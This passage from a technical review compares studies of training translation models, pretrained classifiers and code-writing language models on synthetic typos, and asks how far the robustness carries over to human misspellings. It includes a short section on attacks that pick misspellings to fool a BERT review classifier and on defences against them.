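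Adding more families of edits to training can slightly reduce transfer. Ebrahimi and colleagues also trained a model on noise that was half gradient-chosen edits and half scrambles and natural errors. It had the best average over all the tests in each language, but it did slightly worse on keyboard errors than the model trained only on gradient-chosen edits, scoring 29.36 against 31.18 in French.

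### Classifiers built on pretrained models

The translation models in these grids learned from a few hundred thousand sentence pairs. Later classifiers mostly start from a model pretrained on a huge amount of text, including typos. Eger and Benz (2020), in *From Hero to Zéroe*, built a similar grid of up to ten kinds of edit with one such model, RoBERTa. Besides scrambles, keyboard errors and inserted natural errors, they removed vowels, cut off last letters, inserted punctuation marks, joined words, respelled words by sound and replaced letters with similar-looking symbols.

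They used three tasks: tagging words by part of speech, natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither) and recognising toxic comments. They tested light, medium and heavy noise, which aimed to corrupt 20, 50 and 80 percent of the words respectively, and mixed all three levels in training.

Besides training on one family at a time, they trained on all families except the one in the test, which is the situation of a developer who has prepared for everything but the error that turns up. Their average improvements, in percentage points of the baseline's clean score, were:

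| Training noise | Tagging | Inference | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tested family | 16 | 20 | 12 |
| A mixture of all the other families | 4 | 10 | 9 |
| A single other family | 1 | 3 | 7 |

Training on a mixture of other edit families protected the model better than training on one other family, but never as well as training on the family being tested. Some of the tested families were only partly held out, since a mixture without scrambled middles still contains full scrambles, which are a similar edit.

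The figures for toxic comments overstate transfer. Training on any kind of noise also raised the score on clean comments, from 0.93 to between 0.96 and 0.98 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Training only on joined words raised the score on heavy natural errors from 0.90 to 0.96, the same score as after training on natural errors. Much of the gain must come from something other than familiarity with typos, perhaps from further training.

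Tagging and inference give a cleaner picture. With heavy natural errors in the test, accuracy in percent was:

| Training noise | Tagging | Share recovered | Inference | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 50.06 | – | 56.31 | – |
| Full scramble | 47.83 | −5% | 59.73 | 10% |
| Adjacent key | 54.26 | 9% | 69.52 | 39% |
| All families but natural errors | 56.78 | 14% | 67.40 | 33% |
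| Natural errors | 66.76 | 36% | 84.06 | 81% |

Keyboard training recovered 39 percent of the loss on human errors in inference, far more than it ever did in translation and slightly more than the mixture of all the other families. In tagging it recovered only 9 percent. Two differences between the tasks may explain the gap. A tagger has to label every word, including the misspelled ones, while an inference model can often decide from the words that are still legible. The training set for inference is also about 40 times as large, with 550,000 examples against 13,000, so the model saw many more noisy examples. The results in the bottom row again benefit from a shared lookup table, because Eger and Benz drew the natural errors for both training and test from a collection like Belinkov and Bisk's.

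Training on one family of edits can raise accuracy on another family in one task and lower it in the other. Training on full scrambles raised accuracy on heavily devowelled text (such as "hrmlss" for "harmless") from 41.00 to 69.45 percent in inference but lowered it from 44.69 to 40.30 percent in tagging. On text with heavy keyboard errors, the same training lowered tagging accuracy by four points, much as it had hurt the translation models, but raised inference accuracy by nearly two points.

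Eger and Benz sort the families into three groups by how they affect one another in tagging. The first group contains edits that remove, replace or add characters, including keyboard errors, missing vowels and missing last letters. The second contains the two kinds of scramble, and the third contains only respelling by sound. Natural errors belong with the removals and replacements, which is consistent with the rarity of single swaps in the natural-error collections.

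### When an attacker chooses the typo

Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, changed how the test picks its errors and kept the families the same. They trained BERT, another pretrained model, to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. For each review, an automatic attacker tried every possible single edit to the inner letters of the longer words until one of them changed the model's verdict. One defence was to add a copy of each training review with one random edit. The other added successful attacks to the training data and repeated the process as the model improved. Accuracy against a single well-chosen edit was:

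| Training data | Swap | Deletion | Insertion | Adjacent key | Any of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean reviews | 64.1 | 59.2 | 46.2 | 54.3 | 45.8 |
| Random edits added | 68.3 | 62.7 | 43.6 | 57.7 | 41.0 |
| Successful attacks added | 69.2 | 63.6 | 50.0 | 60.1 | 47.0 |

On reviews without errors, all three models scored about 90 percent. Training on random edits recovered 16 percent of the accuracy lost to swaps and made the model more vulnerable to insertions, although nothing in the paper suggests that the training edits left out insertions. Pruthi and colleagues report that the defended models made few errors on their training data but failed when the attacker misspelled words they had not been trained on. Protection can therefore fail to transfer from one word to another even when the kind of edit stays the same. An attacker who can try hundreds of edits will find such a word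 far more often than a careless typist, so these figures are a lower bound on how well the models would handle accidental typos of the same kinds.

For their own remedy, they trained a separate model to restore the original words before the text reached the classifier. The best version raised accuracy against any of the four edits to 75.0 percent. It was trained on all four, so this result also doesn't show how well it would handle a fifth.

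### Language models that write code

In *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*, Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026) applied the same design to models that write programs from English descriptions. They fine-tuned already capable models, meaning they trained them a little further, on about 30,000 programming tasks, using a program to alter the descriptions but not the solutions. They then tested the models on 161 Python problems and measured the percentage for which the first solution passed all the checks.

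For StarCoderBase-1B, a small model with a billion parameters, they crossed random typos, swapped letters and changes between capitals and small letters:

| Fine-tuning data | Clean test | Random typos | Swaps | Changed capitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Clean descriptions | 21.3 | 17.5 | 18.7 | 14.8 |
| Random typos | 18.5 | 16.8 | 17.9 | 16.0 |
| Swaps | 18.6 | 15.4 | 16.8 | 16.3 |
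| Changed capitals | 19.6 | 17.3 | 18.1 | 16.3 |

On typos and swaps, the model fine-tuned on clean descriptions outscored every noise-trained model, including those trained on the same noise as the test. On random typos, the original model scored 1.9, the model fine-tuned on swaps scored 15.4, and the model fine-tuned on clean descriptions scored 17.5. Noise training therefore seems to transfer very well only when compared with the original model. It improved on clean fine-tuning only for changed capitals, where all three kinds of noise training added between one and two points. One point is less than two of the 161 problems, so none of these differences between noise-trained and clean-trained models is secure.

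Liu and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion because they mainly judge robustness by relative degradation, the loss as a fraction of the clean score. In their table, training on random typos lowered the score on swaps from 18.7 to 17.9. It lowered the clean score more, from 21.3 to 18.5, so the relative loss from swaps shrank from 12 to 3 percent.

A second grid for the same model crosses character edits with changes of wording, such as synonyms, and with rewritten sentences. Compared with clean fine-tuning, fine-tuning on character edits lowered the score on changed wording from 18.4 to 15.2. Fine-tuning on rewritten sentences raised the score on character edits slightly, from 14.3 to 15.2, though those sentences contained no typos by design.

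Their averages over six model versions show much the same pattern. On descriptions with altered letters, words or sentences, the pass rate was 6.2 percent before fine-tuning, 26.3 percent after fine-tuning on clean data and 26.8 percent after fine-tuning on noisy data. One version of CodeLlama-7B scored about four points higher with noisy data than with clean data, while DeepSeek-Coder, the strongest of the six, scored nearly three points lower. For these models, almost all of the improvement came from learning the task. Without the clean fine-tuned models for comparison, it would have looked like an effect of training on typos.

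### From broad families to narrow ones

A family is broader than another if its rule can produce all of the other's misspellings and more besides. Scrambled middles thus include swaps of inner neighbours, full scrambles include both, and free substitution includes every keyboard error. Where the grids contain such a pair, it is possible to compare the share recovered in each direction:

| Task | Narrower family | Broader family | Narrow training, broad test | Broad training, narrow test |
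|---|---|---|---|---|
| French translation | Neighbour swap | Scrambled middle | 73% | 99% |
| French translation | Scrambled middle | Full scramble | 4% | 90% |
| French translation | Adjacent key | Random mix of four edits | under 1% | 64% |
| Tagging with RoBERTa | Scrambled middle | Full scramble | 1% | 13% |

The first two rows come from Belinkov and Bisk, the third from Ebrahimi and colleagues, and the fourth from Eger and Benz. In all four, training on the broader family of edits helps more with the narrower one than the reverse. How much more depends on how far the two families overlap. Swaps and scrambled middles overlap a lot because so many words are short. Training on keyboard errors includes no words that are too long or too short, so the random mix is almost entirely new to the model.

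When neither family of edits contains the other, training on one can lower accuracy on the other. Some small losses look like a general decline on everything the model did not train on. In Eger and Benz's tagging experiment, training on any other kind of edit lowered accuracy on words respelled by sound by one to two points, but respelling by sound changed few words, and most of the models had also lost about a point on clean text.

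Training on scrambled words lowers scores on keyboard errors more than scores on clean text. Belinkov and Bisk's French model trained on words with scrambled middles scored 42.46 on clean text, about the same as the baseline, but only 6.20 on keyboard errors, compared with the baseline's 8.26. Training on fully scrambled words lowered the clean score by 7 percent and the keyboard-error score by 62 percent. Ebrahimi and colleagues found the same loss on keyboard errors in all three languages with models they trained themselves.

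Training on the random mix recovered 50 to 64 percent of the loss from keyboard errors but only 5 to 20 percent of the loss from natural errors. The weak result on natural errors does not fit well with a rule based on breadth, because the mix's four operations can produce most of the recorded natural errors. One reason may be that random edits rarely produce the particular misspellings that people tend to make.

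Another is that Ebrahimi and colleagues' program rejected any edit that turned a word into another word in the vocabulary, so their models were never trained on real-word errors. The homophones and wrong verb endings common in the French collection are often valid French words. Karpukhin and colleagues, who trained on the same four operations a year later, recovered considerably more.

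## The experiment in which mixed random edits helped with real errors

To protect a translation model against human misspellings, Karpukhin and colleagues trained it on random edits alone and tested it on recorded human errors. On German text with as many of these errors as possible, this training recovered half of the translation quality lost to the errors, whereas Belinkov and Bisk's best training on synthetic noise had recovered 8 percent.

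### Random edits in training, human errors in the test

The task was again to translate talks from German, French and Czech into English, with about 200,000 training sentence pairs per language. A character CNN produced word vectors that were fed into a transformer, which processes all the words of a sentence in parallel and uses information from the whole sentence to represent each word. The two earlier translation studies had used recurrent networks, which process a sentence word by word and update a running summary of it.

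The training noise is the mix described earlier, which leaves 60 percent of words clean and gives the rest equal chances of a deletion, insertion, substitution or neighbour swap. Karpukhin and colleagues exempted one-letter words and never let a swap move the first or last letter, so slightly under 40 percent of words change. Because the program draws separately for each word, a ten-word sentence has only about a 1 percent chance of staying entirely clean, but a misspelled word usually appears among correctly spelled ones.

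They kept human errors out of training for two reasons. Collecting such errors takes a lot of work for each language. Spelling habits also differ between groups of people and change over time, so a developer can't predict which errors users will make. They also added no noise to the validation data they used to monitor training.

### How much of the lost quality came back

Karpukhin and colleagues varied how often the test program tried to replace a word with a recorded misspelling. These are the BLEU scores:

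| Source language | Test words altered | Clean training | Noise training | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | none | 34.20 | 33.53 | – |
| German | 2.4% | 32.73 | 32.95 | 15% |
| German | 9.7% | 27.93 | 31.32 | 54% |
| German | 39.4% | 12.49 | 23.34 | 50% |
| French | none | 39.61 | 39.94 | – |
| French | 3.3% | 37.34 | 38.49 | 51% |
| French | 13.5% | 30.48 | 34.07 | 39% |
| French | 53.7% | 11.48 | 19.43 | 28% |
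| Czech | none | 27.48 | 27.09 | – |
| Czech | 1.6% | 26.63 | 26.51 | −14% |
| Czech | 6.1% | 24.31 | 24.91 | 19% |
| Czech | 24.5% | 16.64 | 18.91 | 21% |

At the highest error rate, noise training adds 10.85 points to the translation score in German, 7.95 in French and 2.27 in Czech. Scores on clean text change by less than one point. But much of the damage from misspellings remains. The noise-trained French model scores 19.43 on the most heavily misspelled text, less than half its score on clean text.

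The gains are much smaller when fewer words are wrong. With about one German word in ten altered, noise training adds 3.39 points, which recovers a similar share of a smaller loss. At the lowest error rate, it adds 0.22 points in German and 1.15 in French, and the Czech score falls slightly. Karpukhin and colleagues give only one score per setting, and chance can produce differences this small, so the shares recovered at that rate mean little. Edited prose has even fewer errors. Pollock and Zamora's databases contained about one misspelling in 500 words, and a developer whose users write that carefully would hardly notice the benefit.

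The gains at the highest rate can be roughly compared with those from spelling correction. Belinkov and Bisk corrected their misspelled test sets with Google's spelling checker, always accepting its first suggestion, and then ran the text through Google Translate. This recovered 18 percent of the loss in French and 32 percent in German. In Czech, where the checker often offered a long list of inflected forms, correction increased the loss by 8 percent. Noise training recovered more in all three languages, although the translation systems differ.

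Karpukhin and colleagues also tried human errors as training noise, splitting the recorded misspellings into one part for training and another for testing. The results were much the same as with clean training, though they report no scores. This supports the suspicion that Belinkov and Bisk's models had mostly memorised misspellings that reappeared in the test.

Karpukhin and colleagues suggest that the recorded misspellings vary too little to teach a model anything general. The German list has about 3,400 of them, whereas random edits can turn a single six-letter word into more than 300 strings. So real misspellings are not necessarily better training data than random ones, at least when the collection is small.

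### Adding and removing one edit at a time

To find out which edits helped, Karpukhin and colleagues trained German models on one kind of edit at a time, and then on the mix with one kind left out. They tested all of them at the highest rate of natural errors, where the model trained on clean text scored 12.49 and the one trained on the full mix scored 23.34.

| Edit | Score with this edit alone | Change from clean training | Score with the other three | Change from full mix |
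|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 17.39 | +4.90 | 14.96 | −8.38 |
| Insertion | 15.00 | +2.51 | 18.81 | −4.53 |
| Substitution | 11.99 | −0.50 | 20.23 | −3.11 |
| Swap | 14.04 | +1.55 | 23.07 | −0.27 |

Deletions matter most in both halves of the table, followed by insertions. Karpukhin and colleagues report the same trend for French and Czech but don't give the figures. Substitutions by themselves lower the score slightly, yet leaving them out of the mix lowers it by 3.11 points. Swaps help a little by themselves and add almost nothing to the other three.

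These figures don't show how much of the benefit comes from variety. Training on one kind of edit alters about 10 percent of the words, while the full mix alters about 40 percent. The mix may beat deletions alone because it contains more kinds of edit, more noise, or both. Leaving out one edit also reduces the noise, unless Karpukhin and colleagues raised the rates of the other three, which they don't mention. Two more models would have helped separate these explanations, one trained with deletions in 40 percent of the words and one with all four edits at 2.5 percent each.

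The amount of noise probably doesn't fully explain these results. The mix without deletions scores 14.96, about the same as insertions alone and well below deletions alone, even though it presumably altered about 30 percent of the words, three times as many as deletions alone. More noise may help when the mix includes deletions, but it did not make up for leaving them out.

The usefulness of an edit also doesn't simply follow from how often people make that error. Karpukhin and colleagues counted the share of altered test words that a single edit could have produced:

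| Source language | Deletion | Insertion | Substitution | Swap | Any of the four | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 16.6% | 26.5% | 17.0% | 6.0% | 66.1% | 50% |
| French | 11.8% | 11.4% | 9.7% | 2.6% | 35.5% | 28% |
| Czech | 6.6% | 6.1% | 41.7% | 0.4% | 54.8% | 21% |

In German, people make more insertion errors than deletion errors, but training on deletions helps more than training on insertions. Substitution errors are as common as deletion errors, but training on substitutions alone doesn't help.

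Errors that one edit can produce are most common in German, where noise training also recovers the most. Czech is the exception, because most of its single-edit errors are substitutions and recovery is low. Karpukhin and colleagues suggest that random substitutions imitate human ones poorly. Czech learners, for example, confuse related consonants such as "z" and "s", and a random substitution seldom picks the right pair. The other three edits cover 49 percent of the German errors, 26 percent of the French and 13 percent of the Czech, and the shares recovered follow the same order from highest to lowest. But three languages are too few to establish a pattern, and substitutions did add 3 points to the German mix.

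These counts are lower than those of Ebrahimi and colleagues, who attributed 70 percent of the French errors to the same four operations and seem to have included errors that take more than one edit. Karpukhin and colleagues also counted words in the test text, where misspellings of a common word have more weight than in a list.

The edits ranked differently in a later experiment with nearly the same set-up. In *Word Shape Matters*, Wang, Zhang and Xing (2020) proposed giving models pictures of letters. For comparison, they also trained ordinary transformers with character CNNs on each of the four edits, at a rate of 10 percent. On French text with natural errors, training on insertions alone or swaps alone recovered 75 percent of the loss, substitutions 66 percent and deletions only 33 percent. The mix of all four recovered 70 percent, less than insertions or swaps alone.

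If these figures are right, deletions are not essential, and even swaps, which Belinkov and Bisk had used, can prepare a model for human errors. But there are two reasons to be cautious about the figures. Wang and colleagues' clean-trained model scores 57 on clean French, while the other studies report about 40 for the same collection of talks, so the studies may have scored translations differently. The model trained on the mix also does worse than the clean-trained model on average across the kinds of synthetic noise, even at the rate used in training. It would be strange if training on four kinds of random edit helped with human errors but not with the edits themselves. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because Wang and colleagues repeated their runs and found the pattern stable.

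### The same four edits with a weaker result

Karpukhin and colleagues believe that Belinkov and Bisk's training on synthetic errors failed because it lacked deletions and insertions. They argue that these edits shift letters relative to one another much more than swaps and substitutions do.

The random mix that Ebrahimi and colleagues used tests this explanation, because it contained both deletions and insertions. In each language it recovered less than half as much as Karpukhin and colleagues did, so these two edits are not enough to produce the 2019 result.

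These edits probably explain part of the improvement, because training on Ebrahimi and colleagues' mix worked better than training on scrambles and keyboard errors in the same kind of network. They may not be necessary outside translation, since keyboard errors alone helped considerably in Eger and Benz's inference experiment.

The three translation designs differ in several ways at once:

| | Belinkov and Bisk | Ebrahimi and colleagues, random mix | Karpukhin and colleagues |
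|---|---|---|---|
| Edit types | swaps, two kinds of scramble, adjacent keys | substitutions, insertions, deletions, swaps | substitutions, insertions, deletions, swaps |
| Proportions | equal when mixed | copied from natural errors | equal |
| Words altered in training | every word the rule allows | apparently every word, unless the result is another known word | just under 40% |
| Clean text kept | none added | none mentioned | about 60% of words |
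| Noise | one fixed copy | not stated | fresh on every pass |
| Network after the character CNN | recurrent | recurrent | transformer |
| Test errors | inserted natural errors | same collections and program | same collections |
| Share recovered (French, German, Czech) | 5%, 8%, −9% | 13%, 20%, 5% | 28%, 50%, 21% |

The first column's shares are for the mixture of full scrambles and keyboard errors. The last two columns use the same edit types, so something else must explain the gap between them. Ebrahimi and colleagues copied the proportions from natural errors, which should have helped, if anything. The remaining possible causes are the amount of noise, the clean words, fresh sampling and the network.

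Some of the gap may also come from the tests, which used the same collections of errors but altered different shares of the text. Belinkov and Bisk's program changed 41 percent of the words in the French test set, compared with 54 percent for Karpukhin and colleagues. In the Czech test set, the shares were 51 percent for Belinkov and Bisk and 25 percent for Karpukhin and colleagues.

Among the models trained on clean text, the German transformer also loses more of its clean score to natural errors than Ebrahimi and colleagues' German model does (63 percent against 46 percent), so it had more room to improve. In French, their model trained on the random mix scores higher on natural errors than the noise-trained transformer (21.59 against 19.43), though its test text probably contained fewer misspelled words.

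### Correct spellings in the training text

One likely cause of the gap is that Ebrahimi and colleagues' random mix harmed translation of clean text more. It lowered the score there by 3.1 points in French, 3.5 in German and 4.1 in Czech, whereas the loss in Karpukhin and colleagues' experiment was at most 0.7. A natural-error test still contains many correctly spelled words, so a model that translates those words worse scores lower on that test too.

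The table below uses a different measure to give a rough idea of how much this matters. It shows what percentage of its clean score each model loses on natural errors, before and after synthetic training.

| Training noise | French | German | Czech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belinkov and Bisk, scrambles and adjacent keys | 59 → 52 | 60 → 51 | 61 → 59 |
| Ebrahimi and colleagues, random mix | 49 → 37 | 46 → 28 | 49 → 37 |
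| Karpukhin and colleagues, random mix | 71 → 51 | 63 → 30 | 39 → 30 |

By this measure, the two random mixes are much closer. Both cut the relative loss by about a quarter in French and Czech. In German, the mix from Karpukhin and colleagues cut it by half, and the one from Ebrahimi and colleagues cut it by 38 percent. Scrambles and keyboard errors still reduced it much less in every language.

The measure makes a model that has become worse on clean text look better than it is, as in the code-writing experiments of Liu and colleagues, so the true effect probably lies between the results of the two ways of counting. Still, the table suggests that the first row differs from the others because of the choice of edits, while much of the difference between the two random mixes comes from the damage to clean translation.

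If so, the 60 percent of words that Karpukhin and colleagues left unedited may have been as important as the edits. Correct words let the model keep training on ordinary spelling. They also provide readable context for each misspelled word, which would be missing if every word in the sentence had an error.

In other experiments, too, a model could learn from noise without scoring worse on clean text if enough of the training text stayed clean. For example, when Heigold and colleagues trained their character model on a half-clean mixture, its score on clean text hardly changed.

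In *Revisiting Robust Neural Machine Translation*, Passban, Saladi and Liu (2020) took transformers that could already translate between English and German and trained them further on text in which half the sentences contained only one recorded human misspelling. Their subword model's score on clean German rose slightly, from 28.04 to 28.46. When Belinkov and Bisk replaced every German word that had a recorded misspelling, their score on clean text fell from 34.79 to 25.79. The comparison is loose because Passban and colleagues had about 20 times as many sentence pairs and started from a trained model.

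On text with 30 percent of its words misspelled, training with this sparse noise raised the German-to-English score from 11.48 to 27.51, recovering 97 percent of the points lost to the misspellings. But Passban and colleagues took the training and test errors from the same list, and they didn't try synthetic noise. Their result shows how little noise a model needs to learn known misspellings, but it isn't evidence of transfer to new ones.

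### How much noise, and in what network

The best evidence on the amount of noise comes from named entity recognition, the task of finding names of people, places and organisations in text. In *NAT*, Namysl, Behnke and Köhler (2020) trained recurrent networks on each sentence together with a noisy copy. The noise consisted of equally likely insertions, deletions and substitutions. The word vectors came from pretrained models.

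The main experiment used a noise level of 10 percent and two test lists of human misspellings, one of them from Belinkov and Bisk. On that list, noise training recovered between 39 and 64 percent of the score lost to misspellings across eight combinations of data and word vectors. Scores on clean text changed by no more than about half a point. Results varied little across five repeats of the noisy tests, so these gains are more secure than most in the translation studies.

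This is a second clear case of transfer from random edits to recorded human errors, and it needed neither a full transformer nor swaps. It doesn't settle the dispute about translation, because a network that marks names can work with less of the sentence than one that has to translate every word.

Namysl and colleagues also varied the noise level alone and found that levels between 10 and 30 percent worked best, though any amount of noise was better than none. The test errors came from software that reads scanned pages and confuses letters that look alike, so the best level for human misspellings may be different. In the same experiment, training on the software's actual pattern of errors was at most slightly better than training on uniformly random edits. Matching the training noise closely to the test errors may therefore matter less than Belinkov and Bisk supposed, at least for this task.

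The English results also varied with the word vectors when the task and the noise stayed the same. On Belinkov and Bisk's misspellings, training recovered 39 percent of the loss with BERT, which reads subword tokens, and between 44 and 54 percent with three representations that use single letters. The four representations also differ in other ways, including their pretraining.

For translation, Belinkov and Bisk compared the character CNN with a model that builds each word's vector by averaging the vectors of its letters, ignoring their order. They trained both on the same mixture of full scrambles and keyboard errors. On French natural errors, the CNN's score rose slightly, while the averaging model's score fell from 12.58 to 6.12. The averaging model also became much worse at translating scrambled words, so it seems to have failed to learn the task from such noisy text.

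None of this isolates the effect of the transformer, which is the main difference in architecture between the 2018 and 2019 studies. Passban and colleagues found that a transformer with a character CNN, trained on clean text, is about as fragile as one with subword tokens. With 30 percent of the German words misspelled, the character CNN model lost 57 percent of its score and the subword model lost 59 percent. A transformer that reads individual letters without grouping them into words lost 40 percent. The transformer with a character CNN, which Karpukhin and colleagues used, is therefore not robust by itself, but it may still learn more from noise than a recurrent network does.

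Gupta, Besacier and colleagues (2019), in *Character-based NMT with Transformer*, come close to the missing experiment. They trained some transformers that read letters and others that read subword tokens on text with 5 percent synthetic noise, using much the same edits. The letter-based models were more robust when trained on clean text, but the subword models caught up when trained on the same kind of noise as in the test. However, they report results for noise-trained models only on the kind of synthetic noise used in training, and they tested only clean-trained models on natural errors.

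Gupta and colleagues also found that adding deletions to the training text of a subword model with a large vocabulary and little training data raised its score on clean German by 6 points. A gain on misspelled text can therefore come from better translation overall. This can't explain the gains that Karpukhin and colleagues found, because their scores on clean text hardly changed.

### Fixed or fresh noise

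Fresh sampling is the hardest difference to judge, because none of these studies compares it with fixed noise while keeping everything else the same. It could matter a good deal for rare words. Suppose a word occurs five times in the training text and the model goes through the text 20 times. A fixed copy with an error in every word contains at most five misspellings of that word, repeated on every pass, and never the correct spelling. With fresh noise in 40 percent of words, training includes about 40 newly drawn misspellings of the word and about 60 correct spellings. This should make the model less likely to memorise particular errors and more likely to learn what they have in common.

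The gradient-chosen mix of Ebrahimi and colleagues is the closest available comparison. They drew new edits on every pass and added clean sentences, but kept the recurrent network. The share it recovered came within about five percentage points of the transformer's in French and Czech, but was far lower in German. It is unknown whether its lead over the random mix came from redrawing the edits, adding clean sentences or using harder edits, because no experiment varied just one of these.

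Náplava, Popel and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts*, object that researchers had chosen the amount and type of training noise arbitrarily, and propose estimating both from collections of corrected writing. *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?* (2024) still treats it as an open question whether synthetic noise makes translation models robust to natural errors.

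A direct test would start from Karpukhin and colleagues' training method and change one setting at a time. One model would train on a single saved copy of the noise, another on text with an edit in every word, and a third would be a recurrent network instead of a transformer. All of them would be tested on the same misspelled sentences, and several runs of each would show how much the scores vary by chance.

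## Why some training noise carries over

Comparing training settings one at a time would show which ones matter, but not how training on random edits prepares a model for errors that people make. Researchers have proposed several explanations, most of which fit some results and conflict with others.

### How many misspellings each edit can produce

Some edits have so few possible outcomes that random noise soon produces misspellings that people make. The German word "erfahren" (to experience) has eight letters, so there are only eight ways to delete one letter, and one gives the recorded human error "erfaren". If a program deletes one letter from a word 10 percent of the time, it turns "erfahren" into "erfaren" with probability 0.1 × 1/8 = 0.0125. Substituting one letter can give 8 × 25 = 200 wrong versions in a 26-letter alphabet, so at the same 10 percent rate each has a probability of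 only 0.1 × 1/200 = 0.0005.

This calculation follows from Karpukhin and colleagues' recipe, which gives each kind of edit a 10 percent chance, though they don't make it themselves. The last column below is calculated for a word that appears 100 times in training, with fresh noise each time.

| Edit | Possible misspellings of "erfahren" | Chance of a given one each time | Chance of meeting it in 100 times |
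|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 8 | 0.0125 | 72% |
| Neighbour swap | 5 | 0.02 | 87% |
| Substitution | 200 | 0.0005 | 5% |
| Insertion | 226 | 0.0004 | 4% |

The word has seven pairs of neighbouring letters, but only five can be swapped because the recipe never moves the first or last letter. An insertion can put any of 26 letters in any of nine places, which makes 234 combinations. Eight of these are duplicates, because adding an "h" before the existing "h" gives the same string as adding one after it. Each doubled letter is therefore twice as likely as other insertions, but a model would still have only an 8 percent chance of seeing a particular one.

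The counts are consistent with the results for three of the four kinds of edit. People often omit letters, and deletion noise soon covers nearly all of those omissions, which would explain why deletions helped most in the German experiment. Swap noise covers the few possible swaps even better, but people seldom swap letters, so there is little to gain. Substitution noise rarely produces the substitution a person would make, and training on it alone did not help.

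The counting argument doesn't explain why insertions were the second most useful edit, since random insertions reproduce a given human error about as rarely as random substitutions do. It fits the later French experiment by Wang and colleagues even less well, because insertions alone recovered more than twice as much of the loss there as deletions alone. The argument also counts only exact matches for one word, but a model trained often on "erfahren" without its "h" may also handle "fahren" without its "h" better.

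### Letters that move

Karpukhin and colleagues explain the value of deletions and insertions differently. Both edits change the usual distances between the letters of a word, and the researchers conjecture that training on these edits makes a character CNN more tolerant of letters in unexpected places.

As an example, the table uses a six-letter filter tuned to "fahren". It shows which part of each misspelling best matches the filter and how many letters in that part are in the right place.

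| Edit | Misspelling | Best match | Letters in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | erfakren | fakren | 5 of 6 |
| Neighbour swap | erfarhen | farhen | 4 of 6 |
| Insertion | erfaghren | aghren | 4 of 6 |
| Deletion | erfaren | rfaren | 3 of 6 |

The network keeps only a filter's best score, so an intact "fahren" scores the same wherever it appears in the word. An edit that changes the spacing inside the sequence lowers the score, because the filter can line up with the letters before the edit or those after it, but not both. A network trained on many such words has to recognise them from the part that still lines up, or learn filters that give a good score to letters one place out of position.

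The conjecture fits the German results for single edits, where deletions helped most, followed by insertions and then swaps, while substitutions were slightly harmful. Deletions and insertions shift every letter on one side of the edit, swaps move two letters by one place, and substitutions move none. The conjecture also accounts for the insertion result, which the counting argument doesn't.

This explanation also fits the results better than the comparison Karpukhin and colleagues draw with dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it can't depend on any one of them. Deleting random letters might likewise stop a model from depending on any one letter, but substitutions also remove correct letters, and training on them alone brought no benefit.

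Still, the conjecture rests mainly on one set of scores, and other experiments count against it. Ebrahimi and colleagues trained on a mix that included both insertions and deletions and recovered much less, though damage to clean translation may explain part of that. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, swaps alone helped as much as insertions alone. RoBERTa has no letter filters, yet it handled human errors in Eger and Benz's inference task much better after training on keyboard errors, which don't move any letters. At most, the conjecture describes character CNNs. A direct test would measure how far apart a CNN places "erfahren" and "erfaren" before and after training on each kind of edit.

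### Models that ignore letter order

If tolerance of moved letters were enough, it would be simpler to build it into the model. Belinkov and Bisk did so with their letter-averaging model, which computes a word's vector as follows:

v(word) = (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) ÷ n

Here eᵢ is the learned vector of the i-th letter. The French words "chien" (dog) and "niche" (kennel) get the same vector, and so does every scramble of either. These are the BLEU scores of the averaging model and the character CNN after training on clean text:

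| Source language | Model | Clean | Full scramble | Adjacent key | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Averaged letters | 34.26 | 34.26 | 4.27 | 12.58 |
| French | Character CNN | 42.54 | 1.71 | 8.26 | 17.42 |
| German | Averaged letters | 27.53 | 27.53 | 3.34 | 9.41 |
| German | Character CNN | 34.79 | 1.02 | 6.40 | 14.02 |

The averaging model is immune to scrambling but loses seven or eight points on clean text. In Czech it scored only 3.73 on clean text, which Belinkov and Bisk attribute to the language's complex word forms.

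The averaging model's immunity to scrambled letters does not carry over to keyboard errors or natural errors. It does worse than the CNN on both, and its lower clean score doesn't fully explain this. In French, it keeps 12 percent of its clean score on keyboard errors, while the CNN keeps 19 percent. Many real words have similar letters and so similar averages, and the model has little else to tell them apart because it ignores letter order. A small shift in the average can therefore make one word hard to distinguish from another, even though replacing one letter of an eight-letter word shifts the average by only an eighth of the difference between the two letters' vectors.

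Training the French averaging model on keyboard errors raised its score on those errors from 4.27 to 29.75. Its score on natural errors rose only from 12.58 to 13.16, recovering about 3 percent of the points lost to those errors. The same training lowered the German model's score on clean text from 27.53 to 10.04. In preliminary experiments, Karpukhin and colleagues also tried models that ignore letter order. They found that a CNN trained on synthetic noise worked better, but they give no scores.

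A CNN can learn something close to averaging by itself. If a filter has the same weights at all six of its positions, its score depends on which letters are in the window but not on their order. To see whether scramble training produces such filters, Belinkov and Bisk examined four models for each language, one each trained on full scrambles, keyboard errors, natural errors and a mixture of all three. Each letter's vector has 25 entries, and every filter has six weights for each entry, one per position. For each entry, they calculated the variance of the six weights and averaged it over the 1,000 filters, which gave 25 averages per model, where a low average means the weights are nearly uniform.

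The figures were much lower for the models trained on scrambles than for the others, and almost the same for all 25 entries. They were high and varied for the models trained on keyboard or natural errors, and in between for those trained on the mixture. This suggests that scramble training pushes the CNN towards an average of the letters, which helps explain why it hurts performance on keyboard errors. The scramble-trained French model scores 3.11 on keyboard errors, close to the averaging model's 4.27.

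The intermediate figures for the mixture are harder to interpret. Belinkov and Bisk speculate that different filters become robust to different kinds of noise. If they are right, some filters in the mixed model should have uniform weights and others varied ones. But the average over 1,000 filters would also be intermediate if every filter had moderately uniform weights. The comparison also lacks a model trained on clean text, so it can't show whether training on keyboard errors changed the filters much.

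### Errors that a model can easily spot

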